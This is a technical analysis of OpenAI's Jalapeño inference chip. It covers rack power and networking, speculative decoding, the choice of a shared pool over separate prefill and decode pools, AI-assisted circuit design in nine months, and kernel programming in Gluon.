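A complete system fills two adjacent racks, one holding the accelerators and the other their host computers. Shan and colleagues list the parts, most of which OpenAI named after curry dishes.

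The accelerator rack has 16 trays, called Vindaloo, with eight Jalapeños each. It also has eight switch trays, called Chana. The six in the middle serve the local network and have one Tomahawk 6 each. The trays above and below them serve the global network and, by the earlier estimate, have two each.

The host rack has 16 trays called Katsu, one for each Vindaloo. Each Katsu contains two AMD EPYC server processors, 1.5 TB of ordinary memory and a 400 Gb/s connection to the rest of the datacentre. Eight PCIe cables run across the front of the racks from each Katsu to its Vindaloo, presumably one per chip. The outside connection supplies 50 GB/s for eight chips, less than 1% of what they can send one another. That is enough for prompts and answers, since even an 8,000-token prompt is only about 32 KB at 4 bytes per token.

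Copper cables at the back of the accelerator rack connect the chips to the switches. Each lane uses one pair of wires in each direction. The two wires in a pair carry opposite signals, which lets the receiver cancel out noise that affects both. Each chip has 32 lanes and so uses 64 pairs. The rack contains 8,192 pairs, of which 6,144 belong to the local network.

The cables are passive, so no electronics amplify the signal along the way. This limits their length but saves power and parts. Ho described copper inside the rack as simple, inexpensive and reliable, and expected optics to take over beyond the rack. An optical local network would add about 768 transceivers of 1.6 Tb/s to each rack, one at each end of 384 links, and any of them could fail. Ho said OpenAI also judges optical parts by how quickly technicians can replace them.

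The accelerator rack draws about 130 kilowatts and the host rack about 31 in normal use, for a system total of roughly 160. The host rack's supply allows for 50 kilowatts, so an operator reserving the full amount for both racks would need 180. Sixteen systems, enough for one global domain, draw about 2.6 megawatts. OpenAI's goal of 100 megawatts would power about 39 such domains.

The 128 packages have a combined TDP of 90 kilowatts, or 56% of the total. The rest includes power for the hosts and switches, and losses in the power supplies. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) lists NVIDIA's older GB200 rack, which has 72 GPUs, at 130 kilowatts. At 1,200 watts each, the GPUs account for 66% of that. OpenAI compares chips by package rating, which leaves out everything else in the rack. Comparing whole racks would reduce a lead over the GB200 by about 16%.

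### Twenty-six to one

Even the local network is slow compared with memory. Each Jalapeño reads its HBM at 15.4 TB/s and sends data to the rest of the rack at 0.6 TB/s, a ratio of about 26 to 1. For the global network, the ratio is 77 to 1. A Tomahawk 6 switch forwards 12.8 TB/s in total, which is less than the memory bandwidth of a single Jalapeño.

Which chip holds the weights and caches therefore matters even more than which slice holds them. A chip can read the GPT-OSS 120B matrix from its own memory in 0.29 microseconds, but fetching it would take 7.3 microseconds from another chip in the rack and 22 microseconds from another rack. A 1.34 GB KV cache takes 0.09 milliseconds to read locally and 2.2 milliseconds to move across the rack, and the move alone takes longer than Jalapeño's fastest time to generate one token with Kimi K2.5.

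Partial results for a single token are small enough to avoid this problem. The 25 KB that each chip sends in an all-reduce for one DeepSeek R1 token would take about 0.13 microseconds even at the global network's speed, plus the fixed delay. Large batches can still overload the slower network. For 1,024 tokens on 128 chips, the 29 MB per all-reduce takes 49 microseconds at 600 GB/s and 146 at 200 GB/s, and DeepSeek R1 needs 122 of these exchanges in every decode step. This is a good reason to keep each tensor-parallel group inside one rack and use the links between racks for experts.

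## One kind of chip for every phase of a request

Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI runs every phase of a request on a single pool of identical Jalapeño chips, so the KV cache can stay where prefill created it. Many operators instead use disaggregation, in which they run prefill on one pool of chips and decode on another, and send the cache across the network for every request. That transfer can take longer than generating a token.

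OpenAI is committed to one kind of chip for the life of the hardware, but running those chips as one undivided pool is a software decision. OpenAI could later split a fleet of Jalapeños into prefill and decode pools, as many operators do with identical GPUs.

The Hot Chips slides, as ServeTheHome reported them, divide a request into three phases: prefill, drafting and checking. Drafting and checking make up speculative decoding.

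### Drafting and checking

With speculative decoding, a much smaller draft model guesses the next few tokens. The large model then processes all the guesses in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt, and calculates which token it would have chosen at each position.

*Callo* (2026) explains that the system keeps the guesses up to the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched token with the large model's choice. If every guess matches, the pass supplies one extra token. In OpenAI's example, the draft model runs seven times and the large model runs once, producing up to eight tokens. If the large model agrees with the first four guesses and rejects the fifth, the pass produces five tokens, and the system discards the last two guesses.

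The draft model affects the speed of the answer but not its content, because the large model determines the final token at every position. When tokens are sampled at random, the system accepts some guesses with a probability that preserves the large model's probabilities. For example, if the draft model gives a token a 50% chance and the large model gives it 30%, the system accepts it 60% of the time.

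If each guess has the same independent chance *a* of matching, seven guesses give on average

**tokens per large-model pass = (1 − a⁸) ÷ (1 − a)**

This comes to 4.2 tokens when 80% of guesses match and 2.5 when 60% do.

Splitting a draft model across several chips can make it slower, because the model is small and generates one token at a time. A draft model with a billion weights takes up 0.53 GB in MXFP4, which one Jalapeño can read in 34 microseconds. Eight chips could read it in 4 microseconds, but if the model had 16 layers and the chips exchanged data twice per layer, at 1.5 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges would add 48 microseconds, for a total of 52.

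On one chip, seven turns would take 0.24 milliseconds. An ordinary pass of Kimi K2.5 takes 1.44 milliseconds at its fastest setting on Jalapeño, so a full round would take 1.68 milliseconds. At 4.2 tokens per round, each user would get tokens 3.6 times as fast. This fits OpenAI's estimate at Hot Chips that the technique would cut latency by a further factor of three to five.

The calculation assumes that checking eight positions takes no longer than generating one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the eight positions may need different experts. If DeepSeek R1's router chose experts at random, checking one user's eight positions would use about 57 of the 256 experts in each layer, instead of the 8 used to generate one token. The chips would read far more weights, but they would go through the fixed delays once instead of up to eight times.

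zartbot criticises OpenAI's slide for treating ordinary decode and checking as one phase, since checking does several times as many operations for each weight it reads. zartbot also describes newer draft models that produce all their guesses in one parallel pass, which can move the bottleneck from waiting to arithmetic. A chip specialised for today's draft models might suit these poorly.

### When demand moves

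Suppose an operator has 100 identical chips and assigns 50 to prefill and 50 to decode. This split is ideal while the two phases need equal amounts of work. Then users start to send longer prompts, and prefill grows to 70% of the work. A shared pool would use 70 chips for prefill, so the 50 prefill chips can support only 50/70, or 71%, of its throughput. The decode chips are busy just 43% of the time, but the fixed split prevents them from running prefill.

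| Share of work in prefill and decode | Throughput compared with a shared pool | Efficiency gain needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100% | none |
| 60/40 | 83% | 20% |
| 70/30 | 71% | 40% |
| 80/20 | 63% | 60% |

The last column shows how much specialisation would have to improve each pool's performance to match the shared pool. As zartbot points out, a system with more pools is still limited by the pool with the least capacity for its share of the work.

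Speculative decoding can change the balance of work between phases even when users send the same requests. With seven guesses per round, 1,000 output tokens need about 240 rounds if 80% of guesses match and 407 if 60% do. A drop from 80% to 60% would therefore increase drafting and checking work by about 70%, while prefill work stayed the same.

There is good evidence that the balance between prompt and output tokens shifts. *Crossflow* (Xu, Ardestani and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured the ratio of new prompt tokens to output tokens for four uses of a large fleet. For one use, the ratio peaked at 4.7 times its average. In a public record of agents' requests, the highest hourly ratio on a typical day was 24.5 times the lowest, and the time of day explained little of the variation.

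Operators can't simply reassign chips each time the ratio changes. On a test system, using an unoptimised process, Xu and colleagues needed about 11 minutes to repartition a cluster running GPT-OSS-120B and more than 17 for GLM-5.2. Loading the weights took only a small part of that time. Starting the software, preparing caches and recording CUDA graphs took most of the rest.

The measured losses were smaller than in the 70/30 example. To meet demand 95% of the time in each phase, an operator would need 11–18% more capacity than the work required. A split could therefore break even if it made the chips 10–20% more efficient.

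Software can also recover some of the loss. In Crossflow, the decode pool temporarily takes on prefill work when it has room. On GB300 servers, this raised throughput by 16–17% on average over a fixed split, and by as much as 43% under heavy load. The result supports OpenAI's objection to fixed pools, but it shows that an operator can keep separate pools and let one take on the other's work. This is easiest when both pools use the same kind of chip.

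A divided fleet can also make users wait longer for the first token. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) found this in every split it tested, mostly because requests had to queue. In a shared pool, every machine can process prompts.

### Idle chips and gated units

The idle decode chips in the example still use electricity. If a busy chip draws 550 watts and an idle one draws an assumed 150, the split system would use about 11% more energy per token at 70/30 than the shared pool would. For a company short of power, the lost throughput matters more, because the site must still reserve enough electricity to run both pools at full speed.

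Each phase leaves parts of a Jalapeño idle too. With 4-bit weights, prefill for an 8,000-token prompt needs only about 3% of the memory bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy. Decode for a single user leaves almost all of those units idle. OpenAI gates the units that a phase does not need. Gating means either stopping a unit's clock, which saves the energy spent on switching, or cutting its power, which also stops leakage but makes the unit slower to restart. OpenAI has not said which method it uses or how many watts it saves.

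Gating cannot shut off the HBM stacks completely while they hold weights and caches, because HBM must keep refreshing its contents. Even so, one chip with some units off avoids the baseline power that a second, idle accelerator would need for its package, memory and network links.

Separate pools can also save power, because a decode chip that is waiting for memory can run its arithmetic units more slowly without delaying the answer much. Basit, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose BiScale, which chooses the number of machines and a base clock frequency for prefill and for decode, then adjusts the frequencies as demand changes.

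Gating also doesn't reduce the purchase price. Prefill needs little memory bandwidth, so a chip made only for that phase could use GDDR, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. *SPAD* assumes that HBM costs two to four times as much, at most $12 per gigabyte for HBM3 against $3 for GDDR. The $12 figure is at the low end of industry estimates. At those prices, Jalapeño's 232 GB would cost about $2,800, or $2,100 more than the same amount of GDDR. OpenAI may accept this because power limits it more than budget does, but a long shortage of HBM would weaken that argument.

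### The cost of moving a cache

A KV cache holds one key and one value for each token, layer and KV head, so its size is

**bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number**

Llama 3.1-70B has 80 layers and eight KV heads of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, every token adds 328 KB to the KV cache. DeepSeek R1 stores one compressed vector of 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or 70 KB per token. The table gives the time to move the cache for a 100,000-token prompt over the links in a Jalapeño system, ignoring fixed delays.

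| | Llama 3.1-70B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cache | 32.8 GB | 7.0 GB |
| One chip's link within the rack (600 GB/s) | 55 ms | 12 ms |
| One chip's link between racks (200 GB/s) | 164 ms | 35 ms |
| One host's outside connection (50 GB/s) | 655 ms | 141 ms |

Several chips can send parts of the cache at once. If eight chips each hold one of Llama's KV heads, the transfer within the rack takes about 7 milliseconds. Prefill on those chips would take at least 131 milliseconds, the time for the weight arithmetic alone at peak 4-bit speed. The chips can also send each layer's cache while they compute the next layer, so most of the transfer adds no delay. Over the host connection, which eight chips share, the transfer would still take 655 milliseconds and would become the bottleneck.

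A single move also uses little energy. Reading and writing the 32.8 GB in HBM takes about 1.6 joules at the rate Ma and Patterson estimated. The links and switches add about 5 joules, assuming they use 20 trillionths of a joule per bit. Eight chips drawing 550 watts each would use at least 575 joules for the prefill, so the move adds about 1%.

*Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study from NVIDIA, likewise concluded that existing datacentre networks have enough bandwidth to keep these transfers from slowing DeepSeek R1. It also found that longer prompts need less network bandwidth to hide the transfer, because the work in attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, faster than the number of bytes to be sent. Shan and colleagues say that transfers become a greater burden as prompts grow, which is true of the number of bytes but not of the bandwidth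 needed.

The connection matters a great deal in practice. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) counts the transfer as part of the wait for the first token. zartbot reports that one cloud service with separate pools cut this wait by 40% just by changing its transport protocol. This suggests that transfers are often much slower than the bandwidth alone implies.

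Agent workloads strengthen the case for keeping the cache in place, as OpenAI prefers. Suppose an agent has a 100,000-token conversation on Llama 3.1-70B and receives a 500-token result from a tool. Eight Jalapeños could process the new tokens in about 2 milliseconds at peak speed, but they need the whole earlier cache. If that cache is in the decode pool, moving it within the rack takes 7 milliseconds, more than three times as long as the computation. Keeping a second copy in the prefill pool avoids the move but uses another 33 GB of memory.

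### The case for separate pools

Even with identical GPUs, separate pools let an operator arrange the model across them differently for each phase. Mitra and colleagues simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations on NVIDIA's Blackwell systems. For Llama 3.1-70B, the best number of GPUs sharing each layer during decode rose from 2 to 64 as users required faster answers. For long prompts on DeepSeek R1, cutting the prompt into chunks and passing them through successive groups of layers on different GPUs worked better. With a shared pool, the operator has to find one arrangement that works reasonably well for both phases.

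The gains were largest for models with more than 10 billion weights and for prompts much longer than the answers. OpenAI's published benchmarks are of this kind, with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. But the best ratio of prefill to decode GPUs depended on the required speed. A ratio of 3.5 to 1 worked well only when users could wait, and a ratio of 1 to 2 worked well only when they needed fast responses.

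Separate pools also keep long prompts from interrupting other users' answers. An 8,000-token prompt for a model that uses 30 billion weights per token occupies one Jalapeño for at least 36 milliseconds. A user receiving 100 tokens per second from that chip would fall three or four tokens behind. *PolyServe* (2025) describes chunked prefill, the usual remedy in a shared pool. Each step first includes the next token for every current user, then fills the remaining space with part of a new prompt.

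Adding prompt tokens to a decode step can use arithmetic capacity that decode would leave idle. On a dense 4-bit model, a step with 64 users has room for about 150 prompt tokens before Jalapeño reaches its arithmetic limit. But processing a new prompt in chunks that small takes many steps, and larger chunks slow the step for every user. It is also hard to predict how much prefill a busy chip can handle. Xu and colleagues found that redistributing the same decode work across four machines changed by 11–34% the amount of prefill the machines could safely add.

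Shan and colleagues were surprised by OpenAI's choice because NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs gain significantly from disaggregation, even when both pools use the same hardware. They accept that disaggregation can be the better choice when demand is large, steady and predictable, especially on GPUs that need big batches to work efficiently. OpenAI has enough traffic to meet the first condition. Doubleword's *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* argues that separate pools are always better if there is enough load and the operator can solve the engineering problems.

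Some companies go further and use different chips for prefill and decode. NVIDIA's *What Is Disaggregated Serving?* recommends GPUs optimised for arithmetic in prefill and for memory in decode. *The Inference Unbundling*, by the venture capital firm Wing, presents NVIDIA's pairing of its GPUs with Groq's chips as the same division, with the GPUs handling prefill.

Gimlet Labs, which makes software for spreading a model over chips from different vendors, modelled a system that combined NVIDIA's B200 with Intel's Gaudi 3. Luu reports in *Prefill and Decode Want Different Chips. The Economics Finally Agree* that the combination cut the total cost of serving by a factor of three to four compared with separate pools of H100s. Some of the gain comes from the H100 being two generations older than the newest GPUs, but the mixed system also beat separate pools of B200s.

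Gimlet has also separated drafting from checking. In a demonstration described on the podcast Semi Doped, a d-Matrix Corsair card ran the draft model for GPT-OSS 120B while B200s checked its guesses. The company reported that this improved the tradeoff between throughput and speed roughly fourfold over speculative decoding on GPUs alone. The result challenges OpenAI's decision to keep the two models together. Shan and colleagues defend that decision by arguing that communication between pools can use up the time that drafting saves. Jalapeño may also gain less from a separate card than GPUs do, because small models run inefficiently on GPUs and Jalapeño has shorter delays.

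MatX agrees with OpenAI about using a single design. On the podcast Frontier Systems, Reiner Pope of MatX argued that one well-balanced chip can handle prefill, decode and even training. MatX is developing such a chip, so it has as much commercial interest in the answer as Gimlet does. OpenAI will still use a mix of chips across its fleet, because it also has a deal with Cerebras, whose wafer-sized processors keep the weights in on-chip memory. According to *RPU*, a model with 70 billion weights needs four of these processors.

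### Measurements that could decide it

OpenAI could test its choice by running the same recorded traffic through equal numbers of Jalapeños in a shared pool, in fixed pools and in pools with a flexible boundary. The best arrangement would produce the most tokens per joule while meeting the same limits on waiting time as the others. The recording must preserve when requests arrived, as it did in the Crossflow tests. OpenAI's published runs can't show which arrangement is best because every request has roughly the same mix of input and output. SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark, which uses long conversations of many turns, would be a better test, but Shan and colleagues had not seen results from it for Jalapeño by late August.

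Comparing Jalapeño with specialised chips also requires power readings for idle chips and for each phase with gating on and off. In the 70/30 example, an idle draw of 50 watts instead of 150 would reduce the extra energy per token from 11% to about 4%. For drafting, the useful figure is how long a complete round takes, including communication, with the draft model on Jalapeño and then on a separate card.

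## How AI models helped design the circuits in nine months

OpenAI and Broadcom designed Jalapeño much faster than companies usually design such chips, and OpenAI attributes part of the speed to its own AI models. OpenAI's headline figure of nine months excludes the planning at the start of the project and the testing at the end.

### What the nine months cover

In June, OpenAI said the chip took nine months from "initial design to manufacturing tape-out". At Hot Chips, according to ServeTheHome, it measured the nine months from the initial RTL, the first code that describes the chip's logic. These starting points are the same if "initial design" means the first RTL. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. They date the tape-out to November 2025, so the nine months must have begun around February 2025.

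| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and first design work |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL (calculated from the tape-out date) |
| Later in 2025 | RTL freeze, after which the logic should no longer change |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| Early 2026 | Codex running |
| August 2026 | Benchmarks published for A0, with B0 in the factory |

Accounts differ on how long OpenAI had working chips before August. OpenAI's timeline shows Codex running on them in early 2026, but Shan and colleagues count only three months of work on physical chips before the benchmarks.

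A high-performance ASIC normally takes 18 to 24 months to design, according to 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Tom's Hardware gives the same range. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by the research firm Futurum, describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast. Jalapeño took about a year from concept to tape-out, so OpenAI saved between a third and a half of the usual time. Roach's *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026) credits OpenAI with halving typical timelines. Nine months is half of 18, but the two periods are measured from different starting points.

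OpenAI's June summary also said the chip went "from design to production" in nine months, which overstates the progress. A tape-out only sends the design to the factory. As Futurum points out, the companies still had to test the silicon, raise the yield, build the systems and finish the software. If OpenAI deploys its first chips at the end of 2026, that will be about 22 months after the first RTL.

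### Changing the design until the last day

Chip engineers first simulate the workload on a software model of the proposed chip to estimate how long the chip would take to run a language model. They then write the design in register-transfer level (RTL) code, and a synthesis program turns it into logic gates and reports their area, power and speed. Verification checks that the logic gives the right answers. Physical design turns the gates into a layout, which may show that a signal has too far to travel in one clock cycle.

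In a conventional project, engineers settle most of the specification before they write the RTL. They avoid late changes because a problem that appears in layout can send them back several steps. OpenAI instead let the specification develop during the design work. According to ServeTheHome, its engineers repeatedly measured and verified a design, then revised it based on the results, and made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze.

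Late changes are risky because they leave little time to find mistakes. The first silicon ran all of OpenAI's published benchmarks, so any mistakes left in the design did not keep the chip from working.

OpenAI wrote hardware in XLS, an open-source language and toolset that began at Google. In ordinary register-transfer level (RTL) code, an engineer decides what the circuit does in every clock cycle and where registers hold values between cycles. In XLS, the engineer can describe just the calculation, for example *a × b + c*, and give the compiler a target clock speed. At a slow clock speed, the compiler may fit the whole calculation into one cycle. At a faster one, it puts registers after the multiplication so that the addition happens in the next cycle. The engineer can therefore try a different clock speed or pipeline without rewriting the calculation.

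XLS code also runs as ordinary software, so engineers can test a circuit's arithmetic quickly before they synthesise it. This suits an AI model that tries many versions, because a program can reject those that give wrong answers and synthesis can rank the rest by area, power and speed. 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) ("AI begins to optimise its own 'brain'"), which summarises OpenAI's report of 18 November, describes a similar process. OpenAI's models propose changes to the RTL, then use commercial tools from Synopsys to check that the circuit still does the same job and to compare the tradeoffs.

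### Inside a floating-point multiplier

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a significand (the digits) and an exponent, which gives the power of two. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2² and 3 is 1.5 × 2¹. To multiply them, a circuit adds the exponents to get 3 and multiplies the significands to get 2.25. Significands must be below 2, so the circuit halves the 2.25 and raises the exponent by one, which gives 1.125 × 2⁴, or 18. Finally, the circuit rounds the result to the number of bits in the format.

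Multiplying the significands takes most of the area. A BF16 significand has eight bits, counting the leading 1, so the circuit produces 64 single-bit products in eight staggered rows. A tree of small adders reduces the eight rows to two, and a wider adder sums those. One standard layout, the Dadda multiplier, needs 35 full adders (which add three bits), 7 half adders (which add two) and a final adder 14 bits wide.

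Engineers know several ways to make this smaller. They can feed the rounding bit into the tree, so that one addition both sums the last two rows and rounds the result, where a simple design needs two. The outer columns have fewer bits to add up and finish early, so the final adder can use smaller, slower gates there. A chip built for language models may also be able to leave out circuits for rare cases, such as numbers too small for the normal format.

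Removing registers can also save area. If a multiplier takes two cycles and is split after the tree, registers must hold two rows of up to 16 bits, the exponent and the sign, or about 40 bits in total. In common cell libraries, a one-bit register takes up about as much area as a full adder, so these registers can be nearly as large as the tree. Doing the whole multiplication in one cycle removes them, but every signal must then get through all the logic in half the time, which usually requires larger gates.

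According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's models reduced one multiplier's area by about 15% and its delay from two clock cycles to one. One cycle lasts 0.59 nanoseconds at 1.70 GHz, the speed at which OpenAI was running its chips in August. The shorter delay helps when the next operation depends on the result. It does not by itself increase the number of multiplications per second, because a two-cycle multiplier can also start a new multiplication every cycle.

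The models also made a floating-point adder about 15% smaller while keeping its delay at two cycles. A floating-point adder has to match two numbers' exponents before it can add them. To add 0.75 (1.5 × 2⁻¹) to 18 (1.125 × 2⁴), the circuit shifts the smaller number's significand five places to the right, adds, and then adjusts and rounds the result. The shifting circuits take up much of the adder's area.

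In the vector unit, which handles steps such as softmax, the models changed the adders, multipliers, format conversions and pipeline, partly to reduce the storage of intermediate values. In the matrix unit, they reworked the floating-point arithmetic and the low-precision dot products, which multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results.

A circuit can compute a dot product in MXFP4 without most of the work of floating-point addition. Every product of two MXFP4 values, before scaling, is a multiple of 0.25 and no larger than 36. The sum of the 32 products in a block therefore fits exactly in a 14-bit integer that counts in units of 0.25. The circuit can add the products as integers and convert the total to floating point once, instead of aligning and rounding 32 times. This is one known method, and Jalapeño's circuits may work differently.

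### How much area the chip saved

OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and about 10% in the matrix unit. Standard cells are the ready-made gates and registers that synthesis tools combine into a circuit. Standard-cell area excludes memory blocks and the empty space left for wiring, so the percentage reduction is smaller for the finished unit and much smaller for the whole chip.

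The area saved depends on how much of the die these units occupy, which OpenAI has not published. If the matrix units take up 30% of the finished die and the vector units 10%, and both consist entirely of standard cells, the changes saved about 40 mm². In that case, the same design without them would have measured about 880 mm² instead of 840, over the reticle limit of 858 mm², and OpenAI would have had to leave something out. This fits its statement in August that AI allowed the team "to fit more compute performance into the chip on schedule".

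凤凰网科技 reports that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the smaller circuits work at the intended speed. The percentages compare two versions of OpenAI's design, so they do not measure how Jalapeño's circuits compare with NVIDIA's or Google's.

NVIDIA had already used AI on this kind of circuit. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes PrefixRL, a system that learned by trial and error to arrange the carry logic in adders. It produced a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than the one from industry-standard tools. This reduction is larger than OpenAI's 15%, but NVIDIA's adder works on whole numbers and was compared with a different baseline. PrefixRL also handled only this task, whereas OpenAI used general models that can rewrite many kinds of RTL.

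### Why the August figures were different

In August, OpenAI gave Shan and colleagues an area saving of 8% for the vector unit, but the November figure was 13%. The matrix unit's figure was 10% both times. One possible explanation is that the August figures covered the whole area of each unit and the November figures only the standard cells. If cells make up about 60% of the vector unit, and memory such as register files most of the rest, a 13% saving in cells is about 8% overall. A matrix unit consists almost entirely of arithmetic cells, so its figure would hardly change. OpenAI may also have used a different baseline, and Shan and colleagues note that it did not specify the voltage and temperature behind its August figures.

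The Hot Chips slides also listed a 56% gain on a BF16 multiply over a human baseline. That figure is for PPA, a combination of power, performance and area, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15% reduction in area. Chip designers often compare circuits by multiplying area by delay. A multiplier with 85% of the baseline's area and half its delay has an area-delay product of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 times the baseline, an improvement of 57.5%. The two disclosures may therefore describe the same circuit, although ServeTheHome's report gives no formula for the 56%.

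Accounts also vary on which model did the work. 凤凰网科技 names GPT-4o and dates its first use on Jalapeño to early 2025, about when the RTL work began. ServeTheHome mentions only an internal model, and Shan and colleagues name GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the tape-out, so it cannot have designed the first silicon, but it could have contributed to the B0 revision or to software. Consistent with this, OpenAI said in August that earlier generations of its models had helped design the chip and get it running, while the latest ones were helping to program it. GPT-4o is therefore the most plausible of the named models for the early circuit work, though newer models may also have been used before the freeze.

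### What else made the project fast

The savings in area are good evidence that AI improved the circuits, but they do not show how much time it saved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company took parts that people had already optimised and applied more computing power to them. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he said the models found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks, and that OpenAI's experts already had them on their lists.

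Expert engineers could have made many of the same changes with more time. If ten changes each took three weeks, they would occupy one engineer for 30 of the project's 39 weeks. A team with a fixed tape-out date would probably have dropped most of them and shipped larger circuits. For these optimisations, AI therefore mainly improved the chip rather than bringing the tape-out date forward.

AI may have saved more time in the loops of design, measurement and verification, which OpenAI says AI shortened. OpenAI has published no figures for how long each loop took with and without AI. *Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026) reports that Brockman told CNBC the models' effect on the schedule "was very surprising to us".

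Broadcom is another likely reason for the speed, partly because it can reuse logic from its other custom chips. Futurum gives more weight to Broadcom's decade of packaging experience and its earlier accelerator projects than to AI. In June, OpenAI credited both Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own hardware and software engineers, and said its models had accelerated "parts of" the process.

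Reuse alone probably doesn't explain the nine-month design time, though. Google also works with Broadcom, and 新智元 puts the interval between TPU generations at about two years. The comparison is rough, because a company can finish a design well before it needs the next product.

OpenAI's team was new, but its leader, Richard Ho, was experienced. 新智元 reports that Ho spent almost nine years at Google, where several of the TPU projects Ho worked on succeeded at the first tape-out. Ho had co-founded 0-In Design Automation, which made chip-design software, before joining Google, and later worked at the optical computing company Lightmatter. An experienced leader can rule out bad options early, which matters when a project's specification keeps changing.

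Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Money can pay for more engineers and more computers to run tests in parallel, but it does not guarantee a chip. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own accelerators for much longer without success. OpenAI also had the advantage of starting from scratch, with no older software to support. The chip's architecture repeats one core slice 64 times, so engineers could reuse much of the design and verification work across the die.

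The public evidence is not enough to determine how many of the saved months came from each cause. A faster schedule for OpenAI's second-generation chip would not settle this either, because it could come from better models or from reusing the first chip's designs.

### The same method on other chips

OpenAI's work with AMD avoids some of these complications, because AMD's own engineers had already optimised the circuits and Broadcom was not involved. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU and improved their combined power, performance and area by up to 14%. Blocks of a next-generation CPU improved by less than 10%. AMD has included some of the GPU changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture, which is stronger evidence than a good simulation score.

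OpenAI estimates that the GPU work achieved in under five months what normally takes about a year. It has made no claim this direct about how quickly Jalapeño's circuits were designed. The estimate covers only selected blocks of the GPU, and a 14% improvement in one block does not make the whole GPU 14% better.

OpenAI also tested successive models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processor cores. With a limit of about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra improved both cores the most, and its average score on PicoRV32 was about twice GPT-6 Astra's. The models scored higher when they designed a core from a written specification, partly because they could leave out features such as performance counters. OpenAI plans to add stricter requirements, area limits and timing checks after physical synthesis.

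## How software is written for the chip

Jalapeño's programmers have to make many decisions that a GPU handles in hardware. For example, a GPU's scheduler assigns each piece of work to a core. On Jalapeño, software does this, and it also sets which slice stores each weight and when results cross the chip. A program can run close to the full speed of the memory if these choices are good, but the hardware does little to correct poor ones, which leave cores waiting.

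OpenAI says engineers can describe work for the chip through "local tensors, explicit communication, and predictable synchronization". A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix. This description specifies what the chip should compute, but not where to put each piece of the work, in what order to run the pieces or how early to fetch the data. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's slides describe making these decisions as onerous for a person and assign the task to an AI search.

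The number of cases grows quickly. For example, a model with ten main operations, eight common batch sizes and three sizes of chip group has 240 combinations, and each may run fastest with a different arrangement.

### Triton and Gluon

OpenAI programs Jalapeño in Gluon, a language it built on top of Triton. Triton is OpenAI's Python-like language for writing kernels, and many developers use it on GPUs. In Triton, the programmer divides a tensor into tiles and writes one program, which many cores run at once on different tiles. Triton's compiler spreads each tile over the core's threads, allocates memory and schedules the data transfers.

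Triton's *Introduction to Gluon* explains that the Triton compiler produces efficient code for a wide range of kernels, but hand-tuned code can still be faster. When it is, Triton programmers can do little about it, because the language hides the details that matter. Gluon uses the same compiler stack but exposes those details. Triton's *Gluon Overview* describes this as trading "convenience for control".

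Kernels for Jalapeño use much of that control. Shan and colleagues compare them to assembly language, the lowest-level code that people normally write. OpenAI tunes each kernel individually, and some are about 3,000 lines long.

### One program for each core

On a GPU, each Gluon program corresponds to a thread block, a group of threads that runs on one core and shares its local memory. The hardware chooses the core, so the programmer doesn't know where a given block will run. On Jalapeño, Gluon treats each physical core as a thread block, so the programmer knows which core runs each program and which slice of HBM is next to that core.

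Shan and colleagues report that each program maps to a persistent thread. Triton's *Persistent Kernels* contrasts this with the usual GPU method, which creates a separate program for every tile and has a scheduler assign them to cores as the cores become free. That keeps the cores evenly loaded, but scheduling takes time and doesn't account for where the data is. A persistent program stays on its core and works through a list of tiles, so it can start loading data for the next tile while it finishes the current one, which the usual method doesn't allow.

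The drawback is that the programmer usually fixes the list in advance. Suppose 64 persistent programs share 70 equal tiles. Six programs get two tiles each, and the other 58 get one and then wait, so the cores are busy only 55% of the time. Cutting each tile into quarters gives 280 small tiles, at most five per program, and raises utilization to 88%, but smaller tiles have more overhead per unit of work.

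The order in which a kernel processes its tiles also affects its speed. In Triton's GPU tutorial, making a large matrix multiplication persistent slowed it slightly on Blackwell, from 1,176 to 1,142 trillion operations per second, probably because the cores found their data in the L2 cache less often. A different tile order raised the speed to 1,180. The same reordering slightly slowed the kernel on Hopper, the previous generation, so the best order for one chip may not be the best for the next.

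### A worked layout

Gluon also requires the programmer to choose a layout, the rule that determines which piece of hardware holds each element of a tensor. Triton's *Tensor Layouts* shows that this choice can greatly affect memory throughput. A kernel that copied a matrix on a GB200 at 6.26 TB/s slowed to 0.77 TB/s when the input was transposed, because neighbouring threads no longer read neighbouring addresses. Transposing the layout and the tile shape to match raised it to 6.59 TB/s.

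*Linear Layouts* (Zhou, Lezcano-Casado and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Gluon's layouts follow. Most of the system's developers work at OpenAI. The system writes each hardware number in binary and gives every bit a fixed step across the tensor. It finds an element by combining the steps with XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ.

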